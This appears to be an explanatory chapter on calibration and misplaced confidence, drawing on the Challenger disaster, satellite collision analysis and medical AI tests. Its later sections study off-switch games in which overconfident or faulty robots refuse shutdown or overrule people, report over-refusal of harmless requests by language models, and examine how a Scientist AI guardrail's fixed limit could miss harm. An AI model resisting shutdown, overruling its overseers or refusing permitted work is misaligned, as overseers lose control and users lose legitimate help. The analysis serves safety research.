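As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by stating p. The first term increases with p, so the model should still choose the answer most likely to be correct. In 2025 Mehul Damani and colleagues trained models with this kind of reward and reported better calibration with no loss of accuracy.

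Such training would not necessarily teach a model how to respond to objections. If the training questions contain no objections, the reward does not depend on how the model handles them. The model can also score well by always ignoring objections if they are all wrong, or by always giving in if they are all right. Developers would need a mixture of good and bad objections, with enough information for the model to tell them apart.

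An application could record the model's confidence before anyone objects, then use the Bayesian formula to combine it with the objector's record, rather than rely on the model's reaction. This would work well for an adviser with a known accuracy of 70%. But most users have no such record, so someone would still have to estimate how often their objections are right.

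## When does misplaced confidence become a safety problem?

Misplaced confidence becomes dangerous when it hides a risk that should have changed a decision, when people rely on an adviser that is less accurate than it sounds, or when an automated system has no reason to accept correction. A language model can be overconfident without harming anyone if nobody acts on its answers. Widening every forecast does not remove these dangers, and too much doubt creates other dangers.

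### A risk rated below the threshold

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that otherwise has probability p. On average, the precaution is worth taking if

p > C / L.

An error in p changes the decision only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of this threshold. For example, when the hydrologist allowed for a release from the reservoir, the estimated chance of a flood rose from 0.04% to 5.4%, above the 1% at which the town closes its riverside road.

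NASA's estimates for the Space Shuttle differed by much more. The Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after its launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) recounts what the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, reported: NASA's engineers put the risk of a catastrophic failure at about 1 in 100 launches, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Suppose a delay would prevent the loss of the Shuttle and its crew, but would itself do a thousandth as much harm as that loss. The expected harm prevented would be ten times the harm done by the delay if the engineers were right, but only a hundredth of it if the managers were.

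The Shuttle flew 135 missions, and two ended in the loss of the vehicle and its crew. At the engineers' rate of 1 in 100, the chance of at least two losses in 135 flights is 39%. At the managers' rate of 1 in 100,000, it is about one in a million. The two losses make the managers' rate very hard to defend, though they can't show that the engineers' rate was exactly right.

Both figures were averages over all launches, so neither showed the extra risk of launching in the cold that morning. The elastic seals in the booster rockets, called O-rings, worked badly in the cold, and the temperature had fallen below freezing overnight. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier, and the day before the launch they argued for hours that it was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, then overruled their engineers after NASA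 officials objected. The engineers had a specific reason to expect a failure and understood the seals better than anyone else, so their warning deserved far more weight than a general worry.

Price, a philosopher, concludes from such cases that the worse an outcome would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Institutions already accept more of one kind of mistake to avoid a worse kind. Emergency departments accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent people.

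He applies the rule to the risk that advanced AI could threaten human survival, and argues that people who dismiss this risk carry the heavier burden of proof. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. The comparison is loose because airlines can measure the risk of a flight from millions of other flights, and nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI.

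A common objection to Price's rule is that a large enough imagined disaster, however improbable, could justify stopping almost anything. Price accepts that this worry is reasonable, but replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His reply depends on how reliable those estimates are. The rule is a good reason to investigate a severe risk, but it doesn't determine how large the risk is or which precautions would reduce it.

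### Why worse data can look safer

Widening the river forecast raised the estimated chance of a flood because the flood wall's height was at the edge of the distribution. Widening can lower the estimated chance of a disaster if the disaster occupies a small region near the middle. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) shows how this happens when operators calculate the chance that two satellites will collide.

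Suppose tracking data predict that two satellites will miss each other by a distance D, with an error of standard deviation S in each direction across their path. They collide if the true distance between their centres is less than their combined radius R. When S is much larger than R, the chance of a collision is approximately

(R² / 2S²) × exp(−D² / 2S²).

As S increases, the second factor rises, because a collision becomes more compatible with the prediction. The first factor falls, because the probability spreads over a larger area and less of it lies where the satellites would collide. The product is largest when S is D/√2, and beyond that point further uncertainty lowers it. For a combined radius of 10 m and a predicted miss of 200 m, the results are:

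| Position error (S) | Computed chance of collision |
|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.0007% |
| 100 m | 0.07% |
| 141 m | 0.09% |
| 500 m | 0.02% |
| 2 km | 0.001% |

An operator whose tracking error grew from 141 m to 2 km would calculate that a collision had become about 74 times less likely, an effect aerospace researchers call probability dilution. At 2 km, the computed chance of a collision would be about 1 in 80,000 even if the best estimate was a direct hit.

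This makes a fixed alarm threshold unreliable. Balch and colleagues examine a NASA group's threshold, which treats a computed collision chance above 0.044% as high risk. When the tracking error is 10 times the combined radius, this threshold catches 91% of impending head-on collisions. At 20 times the radius it catches 65%, and above about 34 times, or 337 m for the satellites in the table, it catches none. Tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres, and can reach kilometres when operators look more than a week ahead. A lower threshold would catch more collisions, but the right threshold depends on the quality of the data, so it would differ for every encounter.

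Balch and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Their false confidence theorem covers the continuous probability distributions that statisticians ordinarily use for unknown quantities. For any level of belief and any frequency below 100%, such as 99% and 95%, some false statement will receive at least 99% belief in at least 95% of repeated data sets. To prove this, they take a very small region around the true value. The statement "the value is outside this region" is false, but it receives nearly all the probability in almost every data set because the region is so small.

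They conclude that it is not generally safe to calculate the probability of something that is fixed but unknown. If a faulty thruster pushed a satellite in a random direction, the extra spread in its possible paths would make a collision less likely. Poor tracking changes only what the operator knows, not where the satellites go, so it does not make a collision less likely.

Several readers disagree in the comments on *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, an online post. One compares the proof to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would have been almost certain that the bullet would land outside that circle, and their reasoning would have been sound. Another points out that space is vast and satellites are small, so two satellites about which little is known will probably miss each other.

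A collision probability computed from poor tracking data can be correct and still fail as an alarm. Suppose the computed chance is 1 in 80,000 (0.00125%), and exactly that share of such encounters end in a collision. The probability is calibrated, but an operator who acts only above 0.044% would not act to prevent any of the collisions. Better tracking would leave the average chance unchanged but would show which encounters need action. With a tracking error of 50 m, the computed chance would reach about 2% if the best estimate pointed to a direct hit, and would be close to zero for most other encounters. A low probability is therefore reassuring only after careful tracking. If it comes from poor data, the operator has reason to collect better data.

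Balch and colleagues propose that operators draw an ellipsoid around each satellite's estimated position, large enough to contain the true position with a chosen level of confidence, and move a satellite whenever two ellipsoids overlap. This rule does not use the probability of a collision. If each ellipsoid fails to contain its satellite 1% of the time, the rule will miss a collision in at most 2% of encounters. When the data are poor, with errors of 2 km for example, operators would have to move satellites for many harmless encounters, and one commenter notes that some of these manoeuvres could cause collisions.

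### People who rely on a confident adviser

Someone who can't check an answer often has to judge it by how confident the adviser sounds. Suppose a doctor orders a second test whenever a diagnosis has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If an AI system reports 90% confidence in its diagnoses but is right only 70% of the time, she will skip tests she would have ordered had she known its accuracy.

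*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five language models lower their confidence when they can't give a correct medical answer, using 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. One test added warnings, the strongest of which said that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis. Most models' confidence hardly changed. GPT-4o's average confidence fell from 90.9% to 89.5%, and its accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.4%.

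Tahermazandarani and colleagues treat this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but the warnings removed no facts and left the questions just as answerable. A warning attached to every question, whether or not anything is missing, gives a model little reason to become less confident. GPT-4o's overconfidence before the warnings is the more serious problem.

Their other test replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

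| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Chose a wrong answer with confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 19% |

(The fifth model, a small version of Llama 3, also did badly, but its published figures contradict one another.)

GPT-5 declined to answer half as often as GPT-4o, but it made fewer than half as many highly confident mistakes because it was less sure of the answers it gave. GPT-5 would therefore be safer for a doctor who checks every low-confidence answer, even though ranking the models by how often they decline to answer would favor GPT-4o.

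The test is harsher than a real consultation. The questions still contained all the original information, so "none of the above" would have been a more accurate label for the correct choice. A model might also have picked the closest remaining option because exams normally include a right answer. All five models are older than the leading models of 2026.

These results are about the models' confidence, but harm also depends on how people respond to it. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues reported a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggested that their accuracy improved because they followed fewer of the engine's wrong answers, though they still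 followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

An adviser can protect people by expressing doubt, provided it does so mainly when it is likely to be wrong. If it hedged every answer equally, people could not tell which ones to check.

### A robot with no reason to ask

An automated system can also act on its own confidence. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a simple case. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person, U, is uncertain. It has three choices:

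- act at once, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off.

The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person. If she knows what she wants and always chooses accordingly, she will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. If the robot's estimate of U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is

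μ × Φ(μ/σ) + σ × φ(μ/σ),

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value and φ is its density.

Suppose a robot expects an action to be worth 1, with a standard deviation of 2, so there is a 31% chance that the action would do harm. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and waiting for a person to decide is worth 1.40, so the robot gains 0.40 by waiting. A more confident robot, with a standard deviation of 0.1, gains less than a trillionth of a trillionth. Both robots should wait if the delay loses nothing. But if the delay loses 0.01, the uncertain robot still waits, while the confident one acts without asking.

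If the confident robot is right about its uncertainty, acting alone does no harm. If its standard deviation should have been 2, it gives up 0.40 on every such decision and does harm in 31% of them. It can't detect the mistake from its own calculation, because its estimate of its uncertainty makes a veto look worthless. The hydrologist's estimate of a constant river level had a similar fault, because each contradictory reading could change it less as its uncertainty shrank.

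### When the person makes mistakes

A person with an off switch may use it badly. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a large red off switch. A simple way to model these mistakes is to assume that the person makes the wrong choice at a fixed rate, whatever is at stake. The robot should then wait for the person's decision only if that rate is low enough.

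| Standard deviation of the robot's estimate | Value of waiting if the person never errs | Highest error rate at which waiting is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.40 | 22% |
| 1 | 1.08 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 1.004 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | Almost zero |

A confident robot will therefore overrule anyone who is even slightly unreliable. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a more detailed model. If the person is not fully rational, the robot has a reason to leave the switch working only if it is uncertain about her preferences, and even that may not be enough.

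Overruling someone can be the right thing to do. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that if a person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot that correctly infers her preferences from her orders does better than one that always obeys. It eventually learns to follow only the orders that are best for her.

The result holds only if the robot has the right model of what the person cares about. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models left out some of the features that mattered to the person. These robots obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. In these simulations, leaving out relevant features was more dangerous than including irrelevant ones.

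They also tested a way to detect missing features. Their robot obeys its first ten orders regardless of what it infers. In the version they studied, a robot with an adequate model should agree with nearly every order when it considers that order alone. If the robot disagrees with many of them, its model probably lacks something, so it keeps obeying. This improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen the results of the others after the trial period. Like the checks that compare a model with data, this method can detect only faults that produce a visible mismatch.

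### When the uncertainty leaves out the error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a robot can be uncertain about a person's preferences and still refuse to stop. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which value is correct and can give orders, but one robot in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign and makes it value the risky action at 2 or 54.

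The faulty robot always takes the risky action, whatever the person orders, because both of its possible values are greater than 1. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and the risky action is disastrous, which lowers the average value by 2.5. The other cases can't make up for this, since none is worth more than 2. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to follow it, because the faulty robot calculates that shutting down would be a mistake.

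The robot is still unsure which of the two values is right, but its model gives no probability to the actual fault, a sign error. Designers could add this error to the model, but they would also have to add every other error that might matter, which Carey considers intractable.

He finds that a hard-coded shutdown command restores a positive average result of 0.9 in the same game, because it works whatever the robot believes. The command fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which it operates. The example assumes that one robot in ten is faulty, but the argument for an independent switch does not depend on the exact figure. Engineers are more likely to get one small piece of code right than a complete account of what people want.

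Other critics question whether even a correctly built robot would wait. In the original game, the person knows everything the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an AI system has some code for deleting files, and knows whether it is for the old or new version of an operating system. Only the user knows which version she has. Every combination is equally likely, and running the code has these values:

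| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the AI system always asks first, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old version and agree on the new one, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the system runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The user therefore does better here when the system sometimes acts without asking, even though she is perfectly rational.

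The problem would disappear if the AI system could tell the user which code it had. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. But limited communication can make the system defer less often than it would with no communication, and giving the user more information can also make it defer less often. Neth (2025) adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI system might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences by deferring to them.

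Uncertainty gives a system a reason to accept correction only if asking a person takes little time or effort, the person is reliable and well informed, and the system's uncertainty covers the kind of error it has made. A person is most likely to need an off switch when one of these conditions isn't met.

### The harm of too much doubt

Overconfidence can make a robot hard to correct, but too much uncertainty can make it less useful. Suppose a robot's action is worth 1 on average, with a true standard deviation of 0.1, but its designers have set the standard deviation to 2. The robot will ask permission every time. If the person wrongly vetoes 10% of good actions, the average value falls from 1 to 0.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot is most useful when its stated uncertainty matches its evidence, and that excessive uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more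 actions to choose from.

People also stop responding to warnings that are usually false. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, warned that constant alarms from medical equipment were desensitizing staff. It cited estimates that 85–99% of the alarms required no clinical response. Over three and a half years it had received reports of 98 incidents involving alarms, 80 of them fatal. Some of those alarms were badly set or too quiet to hear, so staff ignoring alarms does not explain every incident. But an alarm that goes off more readily can make patients less safe if nurses respond to a smaller share of its warnings.

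Language models can be so cautious that they refuse harmless requests. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright with its standard safety instructions. That model is now old, but the test shows that a superficial sign of danger, such as the word "kill", can set off a refusal even when the rest of the question makes the meaning clear.

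Excessive doubt also gives control to anyone who objects. In experiments on how models respond to contradiction, one small model often abandoned its answer when contradicted by an adviser no more accurate than a coin toss. A system that controls equipment could be unsafe for the same reason. Milli and colleagues mention a self-driving car that should let its owner take over on a snowy road but should not let a child accidentally switch it to manual driving. To tell such cases apart, a system needs a well-founded estimate of each person's reliability as well as doubt about its own judgement.

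### An AI system that only answers questions

Some researchers propose building a system that does not act at all, which would avoid the problem of correcting a confident agent. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe one, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to give probabilistic answers to questions. The system would have no goals in the world and would keep several theories under consideration when the data did not favor one.

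Bengio and colleagues see three uses for the forecaster: speeding up scientific research, helping people build more advanced AI safely, and acting as a guardrail for AI agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance exceeded a set limit.

Keeping several theories matters most when the forecaster is used as a guardrail. Suppose one theory has a 95% probability of being correct and implies a 0.01% chance of harm, while another has a 5% probability and implies a 20% chance. If the highest acceptable chance of harm is 0.1%, a guardrail using only the likelier theory would allow the action. A guardrail using both would block it, because the weighted average is about 1%. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), an earlier paper by Bengio and several co-authors, proposes a stricter method that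 searches for the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. In this example, that method could estimate the chance of harm to be as high as 20%.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to develop the proposal. The 2025 paper sets out a design and a research plan, so its case for safety is based on argument rather than tests of a finished system.

One objection is that the system might not stay passive. Anyone could connect it to a program that queries it for the action that would best achieve a goal and then takes that action. Its answers could also influence the world through the people who read them. To reduce these risks, Bengio and colleagues suggest training the system towards an objective that does not depend on its effects in the world, or restricting it to questions about hypothetical situations. These measures might stop the system from developing its own goals,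 but they wouldn't stop someone from building an agent around it.

Companies may also prefer agents because agents can do more work. Companies could keep their agents and add Scientist AI as a guardrail, which partly addresses this problem. But they would still have to accept delays and blocked actions, and a company under pressure from competitors might raise the limit.

If none of the guardrail's theories includes the way an action could go wrong, averaging them will not reveal the danger. A fixed limit could also fail, as it does for satellites, because a system with little information about an action's effects may spread its probability over so many outcomes that each specific disaster falls below the limit. Its designers could instead make the guardrail block any action it has too little information about, but it would then also block many harmless actions, especially new ones.
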